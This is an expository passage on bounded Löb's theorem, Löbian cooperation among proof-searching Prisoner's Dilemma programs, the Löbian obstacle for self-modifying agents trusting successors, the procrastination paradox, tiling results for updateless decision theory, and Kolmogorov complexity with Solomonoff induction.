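Duclaux and colleagues describe a program, AntiBot, that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. The search cannot succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate and PA would have proved a falsehood. AntiBot therefore defects against itself, but PA cannot prove this in k symbols or fewer. This means that when a search with limit k fails, no general method can always prove the failure in k symbols or fewer.

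PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, has a much shorter proof that AntiBot defects. Suppose PA proved this in k symbols. AntiBot would then cooperate, PA could prove that too by tracing the run, and PA would be inconsistent. The same argument works for every k. If k is 10^100, a proof in PA that AntiBot defects takes more than 10^100 symbols, while a proof in PA+1 needs only this argument and the few hundred binary digits of k.

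Gödel announced a general result of this kind, now known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936. Applied here, it says that for every computable function f, there are a theorem of PA and a number n such that PA+1 proves the theorem in n symbols, but PA has no proof of it in f(n) symbols or fewer. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski published a short proof in 1971. Let A be the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves "A or φ" for any sentence φ in little more space than it takes to write φ. PA proves "A or φ" exactly when PA with the axiom ¬A proves φ. If some computable f limited how much longer PA's proofs could be, a program could decide what PA with ¬A proves by searching PA's proofs up to a known length. But PA with ¬A is consistent, and no program can decide the theorems of a consistent theory that includes this much arithmetic.

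Consistency also has a bounded version, Con(n), the statement that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA cannot prove its full consistency, but it proves Con(n) for each n, since that takes only a finite check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that any PA proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0.

This bound follows from an argument about AntiBot. If AntiBot's search succeeded, PA would prove in k symbols that AntiBot defects, and in roughly E(k) symbols that it cooperates. These two proofs would combine into a contradiction of some length n, slightly more than k + E(k). Con(n) rules out such a contradiction, and therefore a successful search, so a few more lines turn a proof of Con(n) into a proof that AntiBot defects. Any proof that AntiBot defects needs more than k symbols, so a proof of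 Con(n) needs nearly k. If E is a polynomial, k is at least a fixed power of n.

A proof of Con(n) can be shorter than a check of every string. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can define truth for sentences of at most n symbols and show that short proofs have only true conclusions. The resulting proof of Con(n) has a length polynomial in n. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

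### The bounded Löb theorem

Critch works in a system S that extends PA, writes numbers in binary, and lets proofs introduce abbreviations. The theorem concerns a formula p(k) with one free variable and a computable function f. It has two hypotheses:

1. f(k) grows faster than E(C log k) for every constant C.
2. S ⊢ ∀k (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)).

The conclusion is that there is a threshold k̂ such that S ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

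The quantifier in the second hypothesis rules out the trivial case described earlier. S can prove the implication separately for any particular k, but the hypothesis requires a single proof that covers every k.

The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem. It uses a function g that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). In the table, f, g, p and L stand for f(k), g(k), p(k) and L(k), and c for some constant multiple of log k. S proves each line for all sufficiently large k.

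| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□_g L → p) | Diagonal lemma, with k as a parameter |
| 2 | □_c (L → (□_g L → p)) | Instances of line 1 |
| 3 | □_g L → □_(g+c) (□_g L → p) | Distributivity, from 2 |
| 4 | □_g L → □_E(g) □_g L | Internal necessitation |
| 5 | □_g L → □_(g+E(g)+c) p | Distributivity, from 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □_g L → □_f p | g + E(g) + c is less than f |
| 7 | □_g L → p | Second hypothesis |
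| 8 | L | From 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □_g L | Instances of line 8, since c is less than g |
| 10 | p | From 7 and 9 |

Line 8 has one proof of fixed length that covers all large k, so each instance takes about log k symbols to prove, far fewer than the limit. The argument therefore doesn't lead to an endless regress of proofs about proofs.

### What was wrong with the published proof

Levine reports that in 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. The open problem Levine later published refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires, which indicates what was missing. Line 6 uses the fact that f eventually exceeds g + E(g) + c. The 2016 version assumes only that this is true, but S can't use it in a proof without proving it.

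A counterexample shows that the extra condition is necessary. Let p(k) be the statement that no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in S. Let f(k) be k if p(k) holds and 0 if it doesn't. S is consistent, so f(k) always equals k and grows fast enough. S also proves the second hypothesis. If p(k) holds, there is nothing to show, and if it fails, then f(k) is 0 and no proof has 0 symbols. The theorem as stated in 2016 would then imply that S proves that p(k) holds for all large k. That amounts to S proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The corrected version does not apply to this f, because S cannot prove that f keeps growing.

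### Applying the theorem to FairBot_k

Let p(k) say that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. S can prove this for all k at once by reading the program's code, so

S ⊢ ∀k (□_k p(k) → p(k)).

This is the second hypothesis with f(k) = k. S can also prove that k eventually exceeds E(C log k) when E is a known polynomial, so the correction causes no problem here. The theorem gives a threshold above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k because S is sound.

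The programs may differ in their code and their limits. If one program's limit is m and its opponent's code has more than m symbols, the program may be unable to state what it needs to prove. Critch therefore adds an allowance G(ℓ) to each program's limit, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. A program is G-fair if S proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation within this extended limit. Any two G-fair programs cooperate if G grows fast enough and both limits are large enough. If E(k) is proportional to k, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough.

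Critch applies this to causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. If two such programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, causal decision theory seems to recommend printing "defect", because that could not change what happens in the other room. But the gain from defecting against a cooperator is unattainable here, because no program can ever defect against FairBot_k while FairBot_k cooperates.

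### How large k must be

The theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Levine asks a general question about the ordinary box: if □P → P has a proof with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be, as a function of k and the length of P? According to Levine, a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would give a specific proof length that is enough for the argument, which currently shows only that such a length exists.

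E(k) seems likely to be polynomial, since the only step in Löb's proof that adds much length is the one where the theory verifies a proof it has already found. Duclaux and colleagues proved that E(k) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough to show that the threshold exists, because the argument only has to verify proofs far shorter than k. But even ignoring constants, the bound for verifying a proof of 1,000 symbols is 10^48 symbols.

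Levine suggests starting with an explicit threshold for FairBot_k in one system. An even smaller project would be to program a bounded proof search in a weak theory, run it on two specific agents, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then see whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions. Knowing the threshold would not make the search fast, because the number of strings to try grows exponentially with k.

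### Matches in a concrete proof system

Critch's papers list properties that a proof system should have without fixing a particular system. Duclaux and colleagues specify one completely, which lets them use a symmetry argument. Their system S is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, because every symbol counts as one.

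The argument settles the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, which Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping the actions in both programs must reverse what each does. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the match is the same with the players exchanged. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

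S names programs by expressions that contain the constants, because a plain code number would stay the same when the constants were swapped, and the argument would fail. The proof therefore doesn't cover a system in which "X cooperates" might take more symbols to prove than the corresponding "X defects". Still, the result is what one would expect, because the level-by-level procedure for modal agents gives the same outcome for the unlimited versions of the two programs.

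Duclaux and colleagues also refute the 2022 paper's claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID is a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In classical logic an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects becomes, with a few more symbols, a proof of that implication, and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. DIMCID's defection therefore follows from its own provability. By the bounded Löb theorem, once k is large enough, DIMCID defects against every opponent, even CooperateBot, which never defects. This also settles another of the 2022 paper's open problems, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet.

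The group checked these results in the proof assistant Lean 4. An earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs with proofs written by hand. The new formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks every proof, but people still have to judge whether the definitions express what they should, so the paper lists the ten definitions that all the results depend on. About 96,000 of the lines prove the length-bounded form of internal necessitation, a condition whose proof textbooks tend to leave out.

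### Matches that depend on short consistency proofs

The formalization determines the outcome of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine outcomes depend on how short a proof S needs to show that a search fails.

One of them matches DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is literally CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that a search with the same limit k fails.

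Proving that any such search fails is at least as hard as proving consistency up to nearly the same length. If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could prove any sentence within k symbols, and every search would succeed. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(n), for an n just below k, in little more than k symbols. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore settle the open question about short consistency proofs. If DupocBot doesn't find its proof, it defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

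In the unlimited version of this match, FairBot defects, because to cooperate it would need PA to prove that PA is consistent. With a limit, S can prove the consistency statement that DupocBot needs, and the only uncertainty is whether the proof fits within the limit.

A version of PrudentBot that uses S and the same limit k for both its conditions has the same problem. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. Depending on whether such proofs fit within the limit, it and DupocBot either both cooperate or both defect, and the same is true when it plays against itself. If it used PA+1 for the condition about DefectBot, as in the original design, it would avoid the difficulty with DupocBot, because PA+1 can prove in about log k symbols that DupocBot's search against DefectBot fails.

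### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) describes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. When the program plays a copy of itself, each simulation may start another, but the chain has probability ε of ending at every step. It therefore ends after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 1 per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate every time.

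The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. DefectBot gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half, so a player does worse by switching to DefectBot. FairBot_k is safer because it never cooperates with a defector, but Oesterheld's program can run on an ordinary computer and has no unknown threshold. Oesterheld's program does, however, need the opponent's code to finish in reasonable time. According to Levine, proponents of simulation consider it more robust and easier to understand than Löbian cooperation.

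The basic design reaches only some of the outcomes that program equilibria allow, and it does not generally extend to three or more players. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized it in *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* (2025). If the programs can all read the same random numbers, the generalized version can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. Without shared random numbers, it still sustains more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but Cooper and colleagues proved that no simulation-based program can sustain all the outcomes that program equilibria allow in that case.

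## Checking whether an agent can trust its successor

A program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma only has to establish whether its opponent will cooperate. An agent that builds a successor or rewrites its own code needs a broader guarantee that covers choices it cannot work through in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They say a property of an agent tiles if the agent does not want to drop it from itself or from the successors it builds. The property then repeats from one generation to the next, like floor tiles.

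### An agent that acts on proofs

The agent in the model has a goal and a theory T, such as PA, and it takes an action only after finding a T-proof that the action serves the goal. Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved or nothing of importance changes". (The second half allows an agent that finds no proof to do nothing.) One of the agent's possible actions is to build a child that works the same way. Write C(b) for "the child takes action b", and let □ stand for provability in T. The child's rule gives

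C(b) → □(C(b) → G).

Before building the child, the parent has to prove that whatever the child does will serve the goal:

for every b, C(b) → G.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, rules out checking the child by predicting which action it will take. In their model, the parent may prove things about every action the child might take, but it may not rely on knowing which one the child will choose. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict its smarter successors in detail would already be as smart as they are. People often reason about superior ability without such detailed predictions. For example, a chess player can be confident of losing to a strong program without knowing any of the moves it will play.

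MIRI adds that expected utility maximization, the usual model of rational choice, violates the principle because it assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A parent who knows the child's code would therefore know the child's choices.

### Where Löb's theorem comes in

The natural argument for trusting the child has three lines.

| Line | Sentence, for every b | Reason |
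|---|---|---|
| 1 | C(b) → □(C(b) → G) | The child's code |
| 2 | □(C(b) → G) → (C(b) → G) | Whatever T proves is true |
| 3 | C(b) → G | From 1 and 2 |

The parent can prove line 1 by reading the code it is about to run. Line 2 is where Löb's theorem enters. It has the form □φ → φ, so T proves it for a given b only if T already proves C(b) → G. Nor does it help to treat all the actions together. A proof that φ(b) holds for every b contains a proof of each case, so if T proved line 2 for every b, it would also prove

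□(for every b, φ(b)) → (for every b, φ(b)),

and Löb's theorem would again require T to have proved the conclusion by some other route. This is the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose one possible action, b, would be a disaster. Then C(b) → G is true only if the child never takes b. The child will never take b, because it would first need a proof in T that b serves the goal, and T is sound. But the parent cannot prove that T has no such proof, because an inconsistent T would prove anything.

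The parent lacks a proof that the child won't go wrong, so its own rule forbids it to build the child. This doesn't mean the parent expects the child to go wrong. The obstacle applies only to proofs the parent has not seen. If the child shows it a finished proof, the parent can check the steps and accept the conclusion.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a more practical design with the same difficulty. The agent has a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that nobody fully trusts. This component may suggest another action if it supplies a T-proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and uses the fallback if the proof is invalid. People who believe that T is sound can see that this agent never does worse than its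 fallback. The agent cannot make the same argument about its next version, even if that version has the same design. By Löb's theorem, T could prove the missing step only if it also proved that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

### A different theory for each generation

A parent can trust a child that uses a suitably weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then justify building a child that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀, where the agent can no longer justify a child this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfying because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with a stronger theory doesn't remove the limit. An agent could use a theory T_ω that includes the axioms of every Tₙ, but its first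 child has to use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more rewrites. Larger infinite ordinals have the same problem because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The children can also prove less mathematics. For each starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence from that number reaches 0, and PA can prove that all these proofs exist in PA. T₁ can therefore prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but its child, which uses PA, cannot.

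The chain could instead run upwards, with each Tₙ having axioms stating that Tₙ₊₁ proves only truths. If the theories differ only in their numbering, T₀ can prove that adding 1 to every index turns a T₀-proof into a T₁-proof. Using its axioms about T₁, T₀ can then prove that T₀ itself proves only truths, so T₀ is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid this by weakening the axioms. Tₙ may rely on Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each theory can check this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, so the renumbering argument fails. The resulting theories are consistent, and agents can build successors indefinitely without their theories getting weaker. The drawback is that T₀ proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, because it can show that the collapse would otherwise follow.

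Fallenstein and Soares describe a better upward chain, in which every theory is sound. Each theory relies on the next only for sentences of the form "for every time t, P(t) holds", where a program can check P(t) for each t. For example, P(t) could be "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". They also show how to write a comparison of expected utilities in this form if the agent discounts the future enough for its total possible reward to be finite. The restriction excludes claims that something will happen at some unspecified time. The procrastination paradox, described below, shows why such claims are a problem.

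### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction lets every generation use the same theory. They add a symbol κ to the language, standing for some natural number that the axioms do not specify. For every formula φ, the theory has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ means provability in this same theory. Suppose that the child acts only if it proves that its action is safe for the next κ steps. If κ is positive, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The child starts one step after the parent, so the parent can prove that its own plan is safe for κ steps, as long as building the child is safe in itself. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

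The theory is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n. So if the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, which is all the new axioms require when κ is n + 1.

From outside, we can set κ to any number, such as a million, and conclude that the chain of agents is safe for that long. The agents themselves cannot prove even that κ is positive, because they could then take φ to be a contradiction and prove their own theory's consistency. The construction gets around Löb's theorem, but its main drawback is that it is unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to hold beliefs about κ.

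### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the sentence L, distributivity, necessitation and internal necessitation. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, asks which of these an agent could do without. In the logics the paper considers, the box means that an agent knows or believes something, so internal necessitation becomes "if I know φ, I know that I know φ". The most widely used logics of this kind include or imply internal necessitation, and they also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach shows that these logics become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences.

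The proposed logics drop internal necessitation for both knowledge and belief. They also drop the principle that agents always know what they don't know, because it would imply internal necessitation. Such an agent sometimes knows things without knowing that it knows them, which Ahrenbach considers realistic for people.

But this change isn't enough, because the proposed logics keep necessitation and the axiom Kφ → φ, where K means "the agent knows". The argument against Penrose's mathematician therefore applies to them too. For a sentence D equivalent to ¬KD, the logics prove both ¬KD and KD. This is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960, and it doesn't use internal necessitation. Ahrenbach tests the logics on models that don't include such sentences, so the contradiction doesn't show up.

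The kind of agent Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe couldn't adopt the repair anyway, because its beliefs are the theorems of T, and internal necessitation provably holds for any such theory that includes PA.

### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust in a successor causes the opposite failure. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It waits if it can prove that it will press the button later, and otherwise presses now.

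Suppose also that the agent can rely on its own future proofs. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press the button later. Since such a proof would be correct, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

The paradox disappears if there is a deadline, because at the last step the agent can't put the task off and so presses the button. Without a deadline, each version of the agent relies on a later one to press the button, so none ever does.

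The example also shows that an upward chain of theories cannot be sound if each theory can rely on everything the next one proves. Agents using such theories would all prove that the button will be pressed at a later step, and none would press it, so the theories would prove something false. The sound chain avoids this because each theory relies on the next only for claims about every time, and "the button will be pressed at some step" is not such a claim.

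An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, because it has no proof that its later self will be right, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as set theory's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a fix for one must not bring back the other. For example, Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic logic, which came out of MIRI's 2012 workshop, was partly an attempt to avoid the obstacle, but it turned out to have the paradox in almost the same form.

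The problem requires infinitely many steps, so it may not matter to real agents. It arises because the goal gives pressing the button a value of 1 at any step, however late, and never pressing it a value of 0. Waiting one more step therefore always seems to lose nothing, but waiting forever loses the full value. If the value of pressing instead fell towards 0 with each step, it would approach the value of never pressing, and pressing now would be better than waiting. Whether people's real goals discount the future like this is a separate question.

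### Proving that proofs will exist

James Payor, who found Payor's lemma, described a small tiling result in May 2025. The idea is for an agent to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than prove future safety directly.

A plan consists of an immediate action and, optionally, a successor. A plan is acceptable if its action is harmless and, whatever plan the successor adopts, T proves that plan acceptable. This definition refers to itself only inside the provability operator, so the diagonal lemma guarantees a formula that satisfies it. Every agent adopts a plan only if T proves the plan acceptable, and otherwise shuts down, which is provably acceptable.

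A parent can now justify a child of its own kind. It proves that its immediate action is harmless and, from the child's code, that the child will adopt only plans that T proves acceptable. The definition requires nothing more, so the parent never has to infer φ from □φ. We can make that inference ourselves, reasoning from outside T. Since T is sound, the parent's plan really is acceptable, so the child's plan is too, and so on through every generation.

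The parent never proves that all future actions will be harmless, so we have to judge whether the different standard it has adopted is good enough. Whether the method works also depends on the kind of goal. Suppose we call a plan acceptable if it either presses the button now or has a successor whose plan T proves acceptable. Then every agent can justify waiting, and no agent ever presses the button. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a similar criterion, under which an action qualifies if it is safe or if T proves that it qualifies. By Löb's theorem, every action then qualifies, however dangerous.

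### Can an agent simply rely on its logic?

One reply to the whole problem is that agents, like people, can use arithmetic without first proving it sound. On this view, the belief that T's proofs are true belongs outside T, as a background assumption about how T relates to the world. An agent needs this assumption to act on any proof at all. If it covers the parent's own proofs, it should also cover the child's proofs in T, since they follow the same rules.

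This leaves open how the assumption affects the parent's decisions. If it doesn't change which actions the parent approves, the parent is no different from the original agent and still can't approve the child. If it does, the parent is in practice using a stronger theory, T plus "T is sound". There is nothing wrong with that theory, and a parent that acts on it can build a child that acts only on T. But the parent can't trust a child that also makes the background assumption.

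The defender can respond that the child doesn't need to make the assumption, since all that matters is whether its T-proofs are valid. This works if the child's job is to prove theorems for the parent. But if the child may build its own successor, it needs a T-proof that the grandchild's unseen proofs lead to good actions, and Löb's theorem blocks that proof as before. The response therefore gives only one step of the descending chain. The defender is right that *we* can trust an agent that uses T, but the model concerns what the agent can approve by its own rule.

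### Tiling with probabilities

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as the earlier lottery ticket example illustrated. This removes the obstacle but doesn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches three theorems proving tiling for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. This definition also applies to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system.

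The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before learning which situation it would face. In the standard example, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying gains $45 on average, but paying after seeing heads only loses money, so most decision theories then recommend refusing. An agent that follows such a theory would, if it thought about the game in advance, prefer to turn itself into one that pays, so its decision theory doesn't tile. A UDT agent pays without having to commit beforehand.

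The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single step. Every policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects the payoff. A self-modifying policy is then worth as much as its effective policy, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. They call this result "not very satisfying". The agent chooses all its actions in advance in one calculation, so no agent has to trust another, and the theorem does not incorporate the Vingean principle.

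UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while uncertain about the others. This is closer to what a real agent has to do, but the choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent chooses a red or a green button twice, knowing which turn it is but with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

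The second theorem rules out these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as the action it actually takes. The effective version of the agent's policy is equally good by fairness, so each ordinary action in it is at least as good as the self-modifying action it replaces. Demski and colleagues are unhappy with this too, because the agent trusts itself only on the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

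Their third theorem derives more of the trust from the agent's knowledge of how it decides. Suppose that the agent, having observed o, considers an action that would force its response to another observation, o′. There are five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification.** The action changes the response to one other observation only, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Forcing a response is worth the same as taking a lookalike action that modifies nothing, given that the agent would respond that way anyway.
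- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from leaving the response to o′ to a joint maximization, whose result it does not yet know, as from the best pair of actions it can name now.
- **Action coordination.** It is certain that the best response to o′ considered alone is also the best in combination with its present action.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** It is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what UDT 1.0 will choose.

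By fairness, the self-modifying action is worth no more than the best pair of specific actions. By faith in joint argmax, that pair is worth no more than leaving the second choice to the maximization. Coordination implies that UDT 1.0 would make the same choice as the maximization, and the agent already knows that it will follow UDT 1.0. The self-modifying action is therefore no better than the best ordinary action.

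This theorem fits the Vingean principle better, since the agent does not have to know its later choice. But faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know the move, and say it almost violates the principle. They also call the limits on self-modification severe, and note that the agent needs a probability distribution that can assign probabilities to statements about itself.

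*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the third assumption by allowing an error of up to ε. The proof uses that assumption once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so a self-modifying action can be better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the later choices that a self-modification might affect.

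Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem needs an account of agents that have not yet worked out all the consequences of what they know. This is difficult for UDT because it acts on commitments the agent would have made at the start, when it had barely begun to think. Its beliefs at that point may be almost arbitrary, so its commitments could be terrible. Demski and colleagues want UDT to act as if it had learned from later reasoning unless it has a good reason not to. They can say when it does this for ordinary evidence, but it is not yet clear what should even count as an observation when the agent learns from reasoning. They offer only conjectures about the conditions that would make such an agent tile.

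## Using Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

UDT needs sensible initial beliefs. The standard proposal for an ideal agent comes from Ray Solomonoff, who suggested in 1964 that a predictor should consider every hypothesis a program can express and give more weight to those with shorter programs. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the underlying measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, which is now called Kolmogorov complexity.

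### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a binary string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine U print x and halt. A universal machine is one that can run any program. The programs must be prefix-free, meaning no halting program is the beginning of another, so that U can find the end of a program without an end marker.

This requirement also lets us turn program lengths into probabilities. If U reads its program from a series of coin flips, it reads a particular program of length n with probability 2^−n. No halting program is the beginning of another, so the same series of flips can't produce two of them, and the probabilities of all halting programs add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains that Solomonoff's original sum lacked this restriction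 and was infinite. This happens because some machine prints x whatever its input, so the inputs of each length add the same positive amount to the sum.

K depends on U, but the invariance theorem limits how much. List all the prefix-free machines, and let U read a prefix-free code for a machine T and then run T on the rest of its input. If T prints x from a program q, then U prints x from the code for T followed by q. Therefore

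K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + c,

where c is the length of the code for T and does not depend on x. If T is another universal machine built this way, the same argument works in reverse, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. For example, the shortest Python program for a string cannot exceed the shortest Lisp program for it by more than about the length of a Lisp interpreter written in Python. (The theorem doesn't cover every universal machine. One that required users to type each program twice would double the lengths.)

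The constant matters for short strings. For any string, we can design a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program, so the exact complexity of a single 20-bit string means very little.

### A million zeros and a million coin flips

The Python program `print('0'*10**6)` prints a million zeros. It has 16 characters, or 128 bits, so the complexity of the string is at most 128 bits plus a constant for Python.

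For the results of a million coin flips, a program can simply quote the string, which takes a million bits plus a few dozen to state the length. A counting argument shows that we can hardly ever do much better. To shorten a string of n bits by more than ten bits, we need a program of at most n − 11 bits. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11) = 2^(n−10) − 1.

There are 2^n binary strings of length n, but fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n - 10 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so we can shorten fewer than one in 1,024 of the strings by more than ten bits.

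A fair coin produces the million zeros with the same probability as any other sequence of that length. Complexity distinguishes the two strings without any assumption about where they came from.

A simple string can also look random. The first ten billion digits of π show no useful pattern in their frequencies, so a code based on frequencies would need about 33 billion bits to store them. Yet a short program computes them all. For the same reason, the size of a zip file gives only an upper limit on complexity, and a short program may still generate a file that zip can't compress.

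### Complexity is uncomputable

Suppose some program computes K. We can then write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with complexity above B. This program needs about 2 log₂ B bits to state B, plus a constant number of bits for the program for K and the search instructions. If the constant is 1,000 bits and B is 2,000, the total is about 1,022 bits. The program would then print a string that no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so K is uncomputable.

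We can still approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. The estimate eventually reaches K(x), but no general method can confirm that it has.

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem is about proving lower bounds on K rather than computing it. For every consistent, effectively axiomatized theory F that contains enough arithmetic, there is a number k such that F does not prove "K(x) > k" for any string x, even though K(x) > k for all but finitely many strings.

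The proof uses a program that searches F's proofs for one that ends in "K(y) > k", for any y, and prints that y. The program's length is a constant plus about 2 log₂ k bits, which is less than k if k is large enough. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than k bits would print y, and F could prove this by tracing the run. F would then prove both "K(y) > k" and its negation, so F would be inconsistent.

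Bédard illustrates the theorem by supposing that k is 5,000 for standard set theory. By the counting argument, nearly all strings of 6,000 bits have complexity above 5,000, but set theory could not prove this for any particular string.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor sees a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one. Each hypothesis ν assigns a probability ν(x) to the sequence beginning with x. The predictor combines the hypotheses in a weighted mixture:

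ξ(x) = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x).

Here K(ν) is the complexity of ν's number in a fixed list of hypotheses, and by Kraft's inequality the weights add up to at most 1. After seeing x, the predictor gives probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x) to the next bit being 1 and ξ(x0)/ξ(x) to it being 0. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the observed bit.

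To see how it works, suppose there are only two hypotheses: a fair coin, with weight 2^−5, and "always 0", with weight 2^−10.

| Zeros seen | Weight of "always 0" relative to the coin | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 32 | 0.985 |
| 15 | 1,024 | 0.9995 |

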